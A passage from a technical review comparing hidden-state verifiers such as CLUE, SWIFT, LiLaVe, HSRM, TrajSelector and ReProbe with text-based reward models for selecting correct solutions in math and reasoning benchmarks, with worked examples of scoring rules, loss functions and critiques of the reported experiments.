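CLUE ranks candidates by their distance to the success centroid and ignores their distance to the failure centroid. Suppose a generator has one layer and vectors of two numbers, with the success centroid at (2, 1) and the failure centroid at (0, 1). A candidate at (3, 1) is 1 away from success and 3 away from failure. Another at (1.2, 1) is 0.8 away from success and 1.2 away from failure. CLUE ranks the second candidate higher, although it is much closer to the typical failure than the first is. Ranking by the difference between the two distances would put the first candidate higher,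 but the paper does not test this.

Liang and colleagues subtract the starting vectors to remove the prompt's influence. With a linear score, this would not change the ranking, because all candidates for one problem share the same starting vectors and their scores would shift equally. It can change the ranking in CLUE, because it moves the candidates relative to the centroids.

CLUE is "training-free" in that it fits no weights by gradient descent, but it still needs 20,000 labelled solutions. For a generator with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, its two centroids contain 262,144 numbers, nearly as many as SWIFT has parameters for the same generator.

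The paper's main result is on AIME 2024, with 64 candidates per problem from Nemotron-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Single-sample accuracy was 45.0%, majority voting reached 56.7%, and the ceiling was 76.7%. CLUE's top choice was correct on 66.7% of the problems, and a majority vote among its top 16 candidates was correct on 70.0%. The test has only 30 problems, so the difference between the two majority votes is four problems.

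CLUE seems better at discarding weak candidates than at finding the best one. Across three generators and three test sets, voting among its top 16 candidates beat ordinary majority voting in seven cases and tied in two. Its single top choice beat majority voting in four cases, tied in two and lost in three. Two of the losses were on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Liang and colleagues reused the centroids from mathematics. With Polaris-4B as the generator, CLUE's top choice was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 55.2% for a random pick.

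Liang and colleagues also tested CLUE as a yes/no classifier. It labelled 80.9% of Nemotron's AIME 2024 solutions correctly, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which read the text after the deliberation. CLUE's accuracy on Polaris's solutions was 81.1%, but 79.2% of those solutions were correct, so answering "correct" every time would have been almost as accurate. On WebInstruct-verified, which covers subjects such as physics, law and finance, CLUE was right on 60.4% of Nemotron's solutions and GPT-4o on 54.0%. The paper lists 1,263 and 2,737 solutions for Nemotron, apparently the correct and incorrect ones. If so, answering "incorrect" every time would have been more accurate than either, at 68%.

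The method worked poorly on two generators trained to imitate written solutions, where reranking barely matched majority voting or fell below it. Liang and colleagues suggest that imitation shows a model only correct reasoning, while reinforcement learning also penalises wrong answers and so separates the hidden states of correct and incorrect solutions. In support, they ran solutions from DeepSeek-7B, one of the two generators, through Nemotron and reranked them using Nemotron's hidden states instead. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 80.0%, against 76.7% for majority voting, a difference of one problem. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only four models, which also differ in size and origin.

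### Linear weights and decision trees

SWIFT learns which directions in the hidden states matter, where CLUE treats all of them alike. For each token t, Guo and colleagues join the vectors from all layers into one long vector h_t. Two sets of weights then turn it into a reward r_t and a gate g_t:

r_t = w_r · h_t + b_r

g_t = σ(w_g · h_t + b_g)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The score of the whole solution is the average reward, weighted by the gates:

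R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t.

Suppose a solution consists of only three tokens:

| Token | Reward | Gate | Gate × reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Therefore" | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "=" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "7" | −2 | 0.9 | −1.8 |

The products add up to −1.0 and the gates to 1.5, so R is −0.67. An unweighted average of the rewards would be +0.67. The sign changes because the gate gives most of the weight to the final number and very little to the opening word. Dividing by the sum of the gates also keeps a solution's score from rising or falling simply because it has more tokens.

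On Llama 3.1 8B, h_t has 33 × 4,096 = 135,168 numbers. SWIFT needs two weights for each number and two biases, which makes 270,338 parameters. Guo and colleagues train it on batches of 16 solutions, hold back a fifth of the training data for validation, and stop once the validation loss has not improved for three passes. To test the gate, they also trained a version without it on MATH. Average best-of-N accuracy over three generators and three values of N was 54.8% without the gate and 57.5% with it, and the gated version was better in all nine settings. The gate contains half the parameters, so some of the gain could come from the extra parameters, but the consistency of the gain suggests that weighting the tokens helps.

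LiLaVe replaces the linear weights with gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether the 300th number in a vector is above 0.2, and outputs a value that depends on the results. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors, and sums their outputs. Piotrowski and colleagues give the trees one hidden state at a time, along with its layer and token position, and train them to predict whether the solution is correct. Each solution supplies 80 vectors, so 5,000 solutions become 400,000 training examples. All vectors from the same solution have the same label.

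In their initial experiments, Piotrowski and colleagues also tried logistic regression, a linear classifier, and a small neural network, but the trees were the most accurate and robust. To combine the 80 predictions, they tried the minimum, maximum and average, and the average worked best. A single unusual vector can determine the minimum or maximum, but it can change the average of 80 probabilities by at most 0.0125.

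Both designs score each position separately and then average the scores. They can use any information the generator has already carried forward into a position's vector, but they can't directly compare one step with another. A Transformer can make that comparison but needs more parameters.

### Transformers over steps

HSRM takes the sequence of step-boundary vectors and uses a linear layer to shrink each one to 256 numbers. A Transformer encoder with two layers and four attention heads then processes the shortened vectors together, so the result for one step can depend on the others. HSRM averages the results over the steps, normalises the average, and multiplies it by a final set of weights to get one score.

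Only the first layer's size depends on the generator. For Qwen3-1.7B, it has 2,048 × 256 weights, or about 0.5 million. The encoder has about 1.6 million parameters, which brings the total to 2.1 million. Li and Zhu report about 3.4 million for the Qwen3-14B version, but the layer sizes they give imply about 2.9 million. Training runs for 1,000 steps of eight problems each. Dropout, a common precaution against overfitting, randomly sets 10% of the values inside the encoder to zero during training.

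ReProbe is also a small Transformer, but it scores each step. As Li and Zhu describe it, the probe takes features from every token and combines them within a step, while HSRM takes one vector per step. ReProbe needs a label for each step in training, but it can score a partial solution during search. HSRM's single score doesn't show which step went wrong.

TrajSelector, the heaviest design, uses Qwen3-0.6B-Base as its scorer, a small pretrained language model with roughly 280 times as many parameters as HSRM. The generator is Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. The system splits the generator's thinking into steps at blank lines and takes the last-layer hidden state at the end of each step. A linear layer converts these vectors to the length the scorer expects, and the scorer receives them in place of token vectors. A two-layer head then gives each step three probabilities, for "right", "wrong" and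 a "buffer" class. The step's score is its probability of "right", and the solution's score is the average over steps.

The buffer class reduces the effect of inaccurate step labels. *TrajSelector* uses only outcome labels, so every step in a solution with a wrong final answer is labeled wrong, even if the mistake came at the end. The loss is −log(p_right + p_buffer) for a step labeled "right" and −log(p_wrong + p_buffer) for a step labeled "wrong". Suppose a step has probabilities of 0.6 for right, 0.1 for wrong and 0.3 for buffer. The loss is −log 0.9 = 0.11 if the solution was correct and −log 0.4 = 0.92 if it was not. Without p_buffer, the second loss would be −log 0.1 = 2.30, and a good step in a failed solution would do more damage to training.

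As printed, this loss is exactly zero for a scorer that always puts all its probability on the buffer class, whatever the labels. Such a scorer would give every candidate the same score, and the paper describes no term that discourages this. The trained scorer evidently did not converge to this solution, since it ranked candidates well, and the paper reports that the three-class loss outperformed ordinary two-class cross-entropy.

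TrajSelector's training set has 133,700 solutions, half of them correct. The test covers six competition-mathematics sets with 260 problems in total and 32 candidates per problem. At least one candidate was correct on 168 problems. TrajSelector chose a correct candidate on 137, compared with 124 for majority voting and 127 for EurusPRM, the best of seven text-based reward models. TrajSelector matched or beat majority voting on every set, though nearly half of its 13-problem lead came from one set, BeyondAIME. With 5, 10 and 16 candidates per problem, it led majority voting by 10, 16 and 8 problems, respectively.

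These results show that the design works, but not that it needs 0.6 billion parameters. Replacing the small base model with an instruction-tuned version made the results worse, so the choice of pretrained weights matters somewhat. Training a scorer of HSRM's size on the same 133,700 solutions would be a more useful comparison.

### Two ways to define the loss

The training loss determines what the scorer learns from the labels. The most common choice, binary cross-entropy, treats each solution separately. The sigmoid σ(s) turns a score s into a predicted probability that the solution is correct. If the label y is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, the scorer has given the true label a probability of σ(s) in the first case and 1 − σ(s) in the second. Training tries to make these probabilities as high as possible over all the solutions. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign gives a loss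 to minimise for each solution:

−[y log σ(s) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s))].

Best-of-N needs something slightly different, because it only compares candidates for one problem. Take two such candidates, i and j, and suppose that exactly one of them is correct. Each candidate's odds of being correct are e^s to 1 under the same model, so the probability that i is the correct one is

e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)) = σ(s_i − s_j).

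This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to describe paired comparisons. Li and Zhu apply it to every pair of one correct and one incorrect candidate. With P as the set of correct candidates for a problem and N as the set of incorrect ones, their loss is

L = (1 / (|P| · |N|)) · Σ log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))),

where the sum runs over all i in P and j in N. Each term is the negative logarithm of σ(s_i − s_j). It is close to zero when the correct candidate scores much higher, and large when it scores much lower.

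Suppose a problem has two correct candidates with scores of 1.2 and 0.3 and an incorrect one with a score of 0.5. Each correct candidate is paired with the incorrect one. The first pair has a difference of 0.7 and a loss of log(1 + e^(−0.7)) = 0.403. The second is in the wrong order, with a difference of −0.2 and a loss of log(1 + e^(0.2)) = 0.798. The average loss is 0.60. A small training step would raise the two correct scores in proportion to 0.17 and 0.27 and lower the incorrect one in proportion to 0.44, so the changes add up to zero. The correct candidate that scored below the incorrect one gets the larger increase.

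Cross-entropy on the same three scores also happens to average 0.60. Adding 2 to each score gives 3.2, 2.3 and 2.5. The differences between the scores don't change, so the pairwise loss is still 0.60. Cross-entropy rises to 0.90, mostly because the scorer now gives the incorrect candidate a 92% chance of being correct. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the scorer is no worse at picking the right candidate despite the higher cross-entropy.

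Cross-entropy rewards a scorer for detecting that a problem is hard, even if the scorer can't tell the candidates apart. If only one of eight candidates is correct, a scorer that gives all eight a score of zero, or a 50% chance each, has a cross-entropy of 0.693. A scorer that gives all eight a score of −1.95, or a 12.5% chance, has a cross-entropy of 0.377, which is 46% lower. The pairwise loss is 0.693 for both scorers because each gives all the candidates the same score.

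Cross-entropy also rewards learning the differences between candidates for the same problem, so training with it can still produce a good ranking. But a scorer with limited capacity or data may learn problem difficulty first, because that signal is stronger and easier to find. This is a particular concern with TrajSelector's training set, which seems to contain at most one solution per question. If so, every comparison between a correct and an incorrect solution also compares two different questions, even if the set is balanced to half correct and half incorrect.

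The pairwise loss can't learn from problems whose candidates are all correct or all incorrect. It also does nothing to put scores for different problems on a common scale. For example, HSRM's final bias cancels out of every score difference, so this loss never changes it. Best-of-N doesn't need a common scale, but stopping a deliberation early and deciding when to sample more candidates do, because both rely on a fixed threshold. The two losses can be added together. Guo and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned a text-based reward model as a baseline, using the loss from that model's original paper.

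### How much the loss and the encoder matter

Li and Zhu trained HSRM on solutions from Qwen3-1.7B with each of three losses, keeping the architecture the same. The third loss, ListMLE, requires a complete ordering of the candidates. The labels only mark which candidates are correct, so ListMLE puts the correct ones in an arbitrary order and penalises the scorer for departing from it.

| Loss | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K within-problem AUROC | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 within-problem AUROC |
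|---|---|---|---|---|
| pairwise | 85.93% ± 0.56 | 0.718 | 66.91% ± 0.89 | 0.620 |
| ListMLE | 84.59% ± 1.41 | 0.694 | 66.69% ± 1.40 | 0.614 |
| cross-entropy | 83.91% ± 0.45 | 0.687 | 66.57% ± 2.15 | 0.587 |

On GSM8K, the pairwise loss raised best-of-8 accuracy by two points over cross-entropy, several times the standard deviation between training runs. On MATH-500, the accuracy gap was 0.34 points, well within the noise. The improvement in AUROC is more convincing, at about 0.03 on both datasets. It would be expected if cross-entropy trains the scorer partly to capture differences between problems, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation directly.

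With SWIFT, by contrast, cross-entropy did slightly better than a pairwise loss of the same form as Li and Zhu's. Guo and colleagues compared five losses on MATH, using three generators and best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64. Average accuracy was 57.5% with cross-entropy and 57.0% with the pairwise loss, which they call DPO after a method for training language models on preferences. Hinge loss, which no longer penalizes a score once it is far enough on the correct side of zero, reached 56.8%. Two losses that compare several candidates at once did worse, at 55.1% and 54.4%.

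The half-point lead for cross-entropy comes entirely from one generator, Llama 3.1 8B, where it was 4.4 points ahead at best-of-64. With the other two generators, the pairwise loss was slightly better on average. Each accuracy is also based on only 500 test problems. The experiment shows that cross-entropy is good enough for SWIFT, but not that it is better than the pairwise loss.

The number of samples per problem may partly explain the different results. HSRM had 64 solutions to each training problem and SWIFT had eight, so SWIFT had far fewer pairs per problem and probably more problems with no pairs at all. Cross-entropy can still use the solutions to those problems. If so, the pairwise loss should compare better with cross-entropy as the number of samples per problem grows. Nobody has tested this by varying only the number of samples.

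Li and Zhu also varied the encoder. Their smallest version, DeepSet, has 0.40 million parameters. It processes each step separately with a small neural network and averages the results, so it has no attention and does not use the order of the steps. They compared it with a narrow Transformer of 0.67 million parameters and the standard one of 2.12 million. The table gives the within-problem AUROC of each.

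| Dataset | Generator | DeepSet | Narrow Transformer | Standard Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.7B | 0.670 | 0.662 | 0.670 |
| GSM8K | 4B | 0.615 | 0.629 | 0.638 |
| GSM8K | 8B | 0.635 | 0.645 | 0.682 |
| GSM8K | 14B | 0.652 | 0.641 | 0.649 |
| MATH-500 | 1.7B | 0.591 | 0.568 | 0.597 |
| MATH-500 | 4B | 0.586 | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.595 | 0.595 | 0.577 |
| MATH-500 | 14B | 0.568 | 0.571 | 0.537 |

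The standard version did best with two of the GSM8K generators but worst with the three larger generators on MATH-500. Accuracy varied even less, with the three encoders within 0.4 points of each other for every generator on GSM8K and at most 1.7 points apart on MATH-500. Attention across steps, the main reason to use a Transformer, brought no consistent benefit. The generator's own attention can already put information about earlier steps into the vector at the end of a step, which may leave little for a second round of attention to add.

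The ablation compares only nonlinear encoders, so it doesn't show whether a linear scorer would be enough. The other evidence is mixed. SWIFT works well with linear weights and a gate but loses 2.7 points without the gate. Piotrowski and colleagues preferred trees to logistic regression. No published experiment trains SWIFT, LiLaVe and HSRM on the same solutions with the same loss, so it's unclear how much of the difference in their results comes from the architecture.

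### A sensible order of choices

A natural first choice for a hidden-state verifier is a linear score on the vector at the final token. With the pairwise loss, training this scorer is logistic regression on differences, each computed by subtracting an incorrect candidate's vector from a correct candidate's vector for the same problem. The aim is to find weights that give these differences a positive score. Anything identical in both vectors, including a fixed contribution from the problem, cancels in the subtraction. The fit takes very little computation and provides a baseline that any larger scorer has to beat.

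Even a linear scorer can overfit, since each vector has thousands of numbers and there may be only a few hundred training problems. Guo and colleagues faced this problem in their layer-by-layer test, so they first reduced each vector to 50 numbers. Penalising large weights is another standard remedy.

The validation and test sets should contain only problems that are not in the training set, so that the scorer can't do well just by recognising a problem. Within-problem AUROC is a sensible criterion for when to stop training, because validation cross-entropy can keep improving while the scorer only gets better at estimating how hard each problem is.

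Small datasets make this decision unreliable. HSRM uses 16 AIME problems for training and four for validation. At eight problems per step, the full 1,000 steps would go through the training problems about 500 times, and only the four validation problems could be used to detect overfitting. With so little data, it is safer to use a simpler scorer, or to collect more problems before trying a larger one.

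After that, the next things to try are more positions or layers, then a gate, and then a small Transformer. The pairwise loss suits best-of-N with many samples per problem, while a system that compares scores with a threshold needs cross-entropy or another way to calibrate them.

Each change to the scorer needs several training runs with different random seeds, because the starting weights and the order of the data affect the result. Li and Zhu use five seeds for their main results. In their MATH-500 comparison, the standard deviation between runs with cross-entropy was 2.15 points, so a builder who trained each version once could easily see a two-point improvement that was only luck. More seeds don't remove the uncertainty from a small test set. With 350 test problems and an accuracy of 67%, the standard error from the choice of problems is about 2.5 points. Comparing two scorers on the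 same candidates removes some of this error, because the difficulty of the problems affects both, but confirming a difference of one or two points still takes a larger test set.

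## Comparing accuracy with verifiers that read text

A hidden-state verifier is a useful replacement for a text-based one if it picks correct answers about as often. Most of the evidence comes from two sets of experiments, on HSRM and on SWIFT. In both, the result depends heavily on the choice of text-based verifier.

### HSRM, a small text verifier and a large one

Li and Zhu tested HSRM on GSM8K (819 test problems), MATH-500 (350), AIME (70) and OlympiadBench (523). They used four Qwen3 generators, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which makes 16 combinations of generator and dataset. The verifiers chose among eight candidates for each problem, and the results are averages over five training runs.

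Li and Zhu compared HSRM with two verifiers that read text. EORM is a small Transformer that reads a solution and gives it a single score. They rebuilt it with 53 million parameters, about 25 times as many as HSRM, and trained it with a pairwise loss like HSRM's. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is a process reward model with about 7.6 billion parameters, which they used as released.

HSRM matched or beat EORM in 15 of the 16 combinations. On GSM8K it beat EORM with every generator and scored close to the PRM. On the three harder datasets the PRM generally did better, most clearly on AIME. Li and Zhu plot these scores without listing them, so the exact size of most gaps is unclear.

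They do give figures for a second test, with generators from Meta's Llama family. They trained a new HSRM and a new EORM for each generator:

| Generator | Dataset | EORM | HSRM | Oracle pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 40.3% | 48.4% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MATH-500 | 26.5% | 30.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 75.1% | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH-500 | 43.4% | 47.9% | 76.3% |
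| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 85.2% | 88.3% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 52.3% | 56.8% | 87.1% |

HSRM's lead of 3 to 8 points in all six rows is good evidence that the method isn't specific to Qwen models. But HSRM often fails to pick a correct candidate when there is one. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, at least one candidate was correct on 87% of the problems, and HSRM picked a correct one on 57%. This comparison doesn't include the PRM. It also doesn't include single-sample accuracy, so it doesn't show how much better HSRM is than a random pick.

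Li and Zhu raised the number of candidates from 8 to 64 for all four Qwen3 generators on GSM8K and MATH-500, and accuracy rose by at most 1.2 points. They suggest that many of the candidate pools were already close to their ceiling. That is plausible for strong generators on GSM8K, but the ceiling rises with more candidates. A flat curve can also mean that the verifier fails to select the correct answers that the extra samples add.

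Figures from different parts of the paper can't be combined. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-1.7B, HSRM's accuracy is 66.9% in the comparison of loss functions and 77.3% in a comparison with untrained scores. This difference is larger than any gap between verifiers in the table above. Li and Zhu note that some of their MATH-500 results use an earlier split of the problems, which probably explains it.

Li and Zhu also tested whether HSRM transfers to OlympiadBench after training on GSM8K or MATH-500 alone. With either training dataset, it beat EORM for all four generators and stayed close to the PRM. They conclude that HSRM learned features of good reasoning that are not tied to one dataset. The results support this within mathematics, for solutions from the same generator. But staying close to the PRM is a fairly weak test, because all the verifiers were far below the ceiling on OlympiadBench and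 the PRM's lead was small compared with that gap.

### Scores that need no training

HSRM's lead is much smaller over scores that need no training at all. Li and Zhu computed several of these for the same 16 combinations: the sum and the average of the token log-probabilities, the solution's length, its number of steps, and two measures based on entropy. Entropy is high when the generator spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. For each combination, they report the untrained score that picked best on the test problems. The table shows HSRM's best-of-8 accuracy minus the accuracy of that score, in percentage points:

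| Dataset | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +2.4 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| MATH-500 | +0.9 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| AIME | +1.7 | 0.0 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| OlympiadBench | +1.6 | +0.9 | +1.6 | +0.6 |

HSRM wins 12 times, ties twice and loses twice, with an average lead of 0.6 points. The AIME row is very weak evidence, because the test has 70 problems and each is worth 1.4 points. HSRM's gain with the smallest generator and its loss with the 8B generator each amount to about one problem.

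This comparison favours the untrained scores, since Li and Zhu chose the best one for each combination after seeing the results, while someone building a system has to choose in advance. The sum of log-probabilities came first most often, but in only seven of the 16 combinations. HSRM's average lead over any single score must be at least 0.6 points and is probably larger, though the paper doesn't give results for any one score across all the combinations.

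Li and Zhu don't report majority voting, and neither do Guo and colleagues in their main comparison. This is a serious omission because other hidden-state verifiers have had mixed results against voting. TrajSelector beat it, but CLUE's top choice lost to it in three of nine tests. The leads in the table are small enough that a majority vote among the same eight candidates may well match HSRM on some of these datasets.

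### Was the small text verifier a fair test?

To find out where HSRM's advantage comes from, Li and Zhu changed its input. They used GSM8K solutions from Qwen3-1.7B and trained one version on the solution's text, one on hidden states and one on both:

| Input | Parameters | Best-of-8 accuracy | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| text only | 2.56 million | 82.2% | 0.519 |
| final hidden state, last layer | 2.12 million | 86.1% | 0.691 |
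| step-boundary hidden states, top four layers | 3.69 million | 86.9% | 0.724 |
| text and hidden states, top four layers | 4.77 million | 86.2% | 0.707 |

An AUROC of 0.519 is close to chance, so the text-only version could barely tell correct candidates from incorrect ones. Its accuracy of 82.2% is probably near what random selection would get. A single hidden state gave a much better ranking with fewer parameters. Li and Zhu conclude that the improvement comes from the hidden states, not the verifier's design.

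This experiment mainly measures how much pretraining helps, so its result should not be generalized to all verifiers that read text. The text-only encoder started from random weights and had to learn what words mean and how arithmetic works from solutions to only 500 problems. The generator learned all this in pretraining, and a scorer that reads its hidden states benefits from that. The generator computes those hidden states from the text and its own fixed weights, so a text reader with enough knowledge could in principle work out anything they reveal about the solution. The experiment does not show whether another pretrained model's hidden states would work as well.

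EORM may have the same handicap. Li and Zhu don't say whether its weights came from a pretrained model, but it has only two layers, which would be unusual for a pretrained language model, so its weights probably started out random. The problem would be worst on AIME, where the training split has 16 problems and about 1,000 solutions. If EORM did start from random weights, the result in 15 of 16 combinations shows only that HSRM beats a text reader that has learned very little about language or mathematics.

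The PRM is a better test because it has both pretraining and extensive training on mathematics. The comparison is still uneven, partly in HSRM's favour. HSRM was trained on problems from the same dataset with solutions from the same generator, while the PRM was not trained on those solutions. Li and Zhu ranked candidates by the PRM's score for the last step, to match the outcome labels used to train HSRM. This probably matters little, because Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences between such ways of turning step scores into a ranking.

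### SWIFT and larger reward models

Guo and colleagues compared SWIFT with six text-based reward models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They used three generators (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B), 500 test problems per dataset, and 4, 16 or 64 candidates per problem. They also fine-tuned one of the reward models, Eurus-7B, on solutions from the same training set as SWIFT's. The table gives accuracy averaged over the nine combinations of generator and number of candidates:

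| Dataset | SWIFT | Best of the six as released | Fine-tuned Eurus-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 57.5% | 52.9% | 51.1% |
| GSM8K | 89.0% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| AQuA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) | 72.8% | 70.2% | 67.9% |
| Imbue Code Comprehension | 71.7% | 62.4% | 63.7% |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 80.8% | 73.8% | 77.8% |
| CoinFlip (symbolic reasoning) | 93.3% | 72.0% | 93.2% |

SWIFT has the highest average accuracy on every dataset. Its lead on MATH is convincing because it beat Skywork, the best of the six there, in all nine combinations. A single attempt on MATH is right 45.7% of the time on average, so SWIFT adds about 12 points and Skywork about 7. On GSM8K, fine-tuned Eurus beat SWIFT in two of the nine combinations and was 0.6 points behind on average, so the two are practically level, as they are on CoinFlip.

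Much of SWIFT's lead over the released models comes from training on the task. Fine-tuning raised Eurus's accuracy from 46.5% to 67.9% on AQuA-RAT and from 72.0% to 93.2% on CoinFlip, but made almost no difference on MATH. Averaged over the six datasets, SWIFT is 8.1 points ahead of the best released model and 3.8 points ahead of fine-tuned Eurus.

Several released verifiers did worse when they had more candidates to choose from. On AQuA-RAT, a single attempt by Ministral 8B is right 56.6% of the time. The solution Eurus chose was right 48.4% of the time with four candidates, 34.6% with 16 and 27.2% with 64. Random scores would have left accuracy at 56.6%, so Eurus must have tended to score wrong solutions above correct ones, and a larger pool gave it more wrong solutions to choose from. SWIFT's accuracy on the same candidates rose from 75.2% to 78.0% as the pool grew. Math-Shepherd, a 7B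 process reward model, also did worse with more candidates, falling from 54.8% to 43.4% on GSM8K with Llama 3.2 3B.

The required answer format may explain part of this. The AQuA-RAT prompt requires a single boxed letter at the end and states that any other ending will count as incorrect. A reward model that judges the reasoning could easily give a high score to a well-argued solution with no boxed letter. Fine-tuning raised Eurus's accuracy with 64 Ministral candidates from 27.2% to 71.0%, so its errors must have been easy to correct through training. If the format was the cause, some of SWIFT's advantage over the released models comes from learning the labelling rules. Guo and colleagues don't test whether it was.

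Fine-tuned Eurus is a fairer comparison than EORM because it is a pretrained text verifier fine-tuned on the same training problems. SWIFT's lead over it suggests that the advantage of hidden states isn't due only to weak text baselines. But more thorough fine-tuning of Eurus would probably have narrowed the gap. To save resources, Guo and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They also describe pairing one correct solution with one incorrect solution to each problem, so Eurus may have been trained on only two of the eight solutions per problem that SWIFT used.

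No experiment compares SWIFT and HSRM on the same candidates. With Llama 3.1 8B, SWIFT's accuracy on MATH was 55.4% with four candidates and 59.4% with 16. HSRM's 56.8% on MATH-500 with eight candidates falls between the two. The test problems and sampling settings differ, so neither method is obviously better from these results.

### A closer comparison, and tests outside mathematics

Ni and colleagues tested ReProbe against several PRMs, including Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which beat HSRM on the harder datasets but was not among SWIFT's six baselines. Their main generator was Qwen3-8B, which wrote ten candidates for each mathematics or question-answering problem and five for each planning problem. Every verifier scored individual steps.

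One of the opponents, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800k, makes this the nearest thing to a like-for-like test. Its training data came from the same collection of problems as ReProbe's, although it had about eight times as many solutions. The table shows the two versions of ReProbe that read hidden states, one trained on the generator's own step labels and the other on DeepSeek-R1's:

| Method of choosing | Mathematics (3 datasets) | Planning and questions (5 datasets) | All 8 |
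|---|---|---|---|
| single attempt | 87.4% | 43.3% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800k | 88.1% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 89.2% | 44.8% | 61.5% |
| ReProbe, generator's labels | 89.7% | 45.8% | 62.3% |
| ReProbe, DeepSeek-R1's labels | 87.6% | 46.4% | 61.9% |

ReProbe did about as well as the PRMs in mathematics and slightly better elsewhere, even though it was trained only on mathematical problems. Nearly all of its lead outside mathematics comes from one trip-planning dataset, where its two versions scored 13.1% and 15.0% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 7.2%. Averaged over the eight datasets, the best verifier in the table scored only 2.5 points higher than a single attempt, while a perfect verifier would have scored 16 points higher, at about 76%.

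Ni and colleagues report results for majority voting on three of the datasets. It was right on 97.6% of GSM8K problems, while both hidden-state versions of ReProbe scored 96.1%. On the question-answering datasets StrategyQA and ScienceQA, both versions beat majority voting by 1.5 to 4.4 points.

ReProbe had a clearer advantage in beam search, where an accurate step score has more chances to help. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averaged 70.7% over seven datasets, which was 2.5 and 5.9 points below ReProbe's two hidden-state versions.

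The results were weaker with a generator that deliberates before answering. With Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode and ten candidates per problem, ReProbe averaged 60.6% over five datasets, the same as ranking by average token log-probability. Universal-PRM, another 7B model, reached 63.0%. On ScienceQA, ReProbe's choice was right 45.9% of the time, compared with 48.3% for a single attempt, so it did worse than choosing at random. ReProbe had only a third of the usual training data in this test, which may partly explain the weaker results.

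Only one of these experiments uses a generator larger than 14 billion parameters. Ni and colleagues tested how well ReProbe detects wrong steps in Qwen3-32B's reasoning, but not how well it picks solutions. Over eight datasets, ReProbe's average PR-AUC was 0.585, compared with 0.613 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The PRM's lead comes entirely from GSM8K, where it scored 0.930 and ReProbe scored 0.535. On the other seven datasets, ReProbe averaged slightly higher, at 0.592 compared with 0.568. These results show no sign that error detection from hidden states generally fails at 32 billion parameters, but whether hidden states can be used to pick solutions from much larger generators is still open.

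### Text verifiers that reason before scoring

Some newer text-based verifiers are stronger than PRMs like these. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write out a detailed check of each solution before scoring it. The model makes two passes over every solution. In the forward pass, it starts from the problem and checks whether each step follows from the ones before it. In the backward pass, it starts from the final answer and checks whether the conditions that answer depends on hold in the problem. In each pass, the model plans its checks, works through them with up to three calls to a Python interpreter, and ends with a verdict. The solution's score is the probability of "True" at the verdict, averaged over the two passes.

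The comparison used a fixed pool of 128 candidates per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These are the accuracies when the verifiers choose among all 128:

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Gaokao 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 87.6% | 53.8% | 39.7% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 70.2% | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, no verifier training | 92.2% | 72.4% | 51.9% | 36.7% |
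| AgentV-RL verifier | 93.3% | 79.0% | 57.4% | 53.3% |

On MATH-500, the trained verifier was 8.8 points ahead of the PRM. Qwen3-4B, with no training as a verifier, was 2.2 points ahead when asked to reason about each solution. Without running Python code, the trained verifier still scored 77.4%, keeping most of its gain over Qwen3-4B. The 6.6-point lead on AIME 2024 amounts to two problems out of 30.

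HSRM trailed the same PRM on hard mathematics, so it would probably trail a reasoning verifier by more. This inference is indirect because Zhang and colleagues tested no hidden-state verifier and used a different generator and 16 times as many candidates. On GSM8K, however, the PRM beat the reasoning verifier by 2.1 points and HSRM nearly matched the PRM, so there is little sign that elaborate checking is worthwhile on easy problems.

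On MATH, SWIFT scored 4.6 points higher than the best of its six baselines, a Skywork model. In the table, Skywork-V2, a later relative of that model, was 16.4 points behind the PRM on MATH-500. SWIFT's lead therefore doesn't guarantee that it would beat a strong PRM, let alone a reasoning verifier.

A reasoning verifier can do work that the generator never did, such as redoing a calculation, substituting the answer into the original equation or, if it is the stronger model, solving the problem itself. A hidden-state verifier can use only what the generator computed while writing. If the generator misunderstood the problem and nothing in its later computation reflects the mistake, the hidden-state verifier can't detect it.

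The extra work takes a lot of computation, about 8,300 tokens for each candidate that the AgentV-RL verifier checks. A system with a hidden-state verifier could use that computation to sample more candidates instead. But HSRM's results were flat between 8 and 64 candidates, which suggests that sampling more wouldn't close the accuracy gap on hard problems, at least with that verifier.

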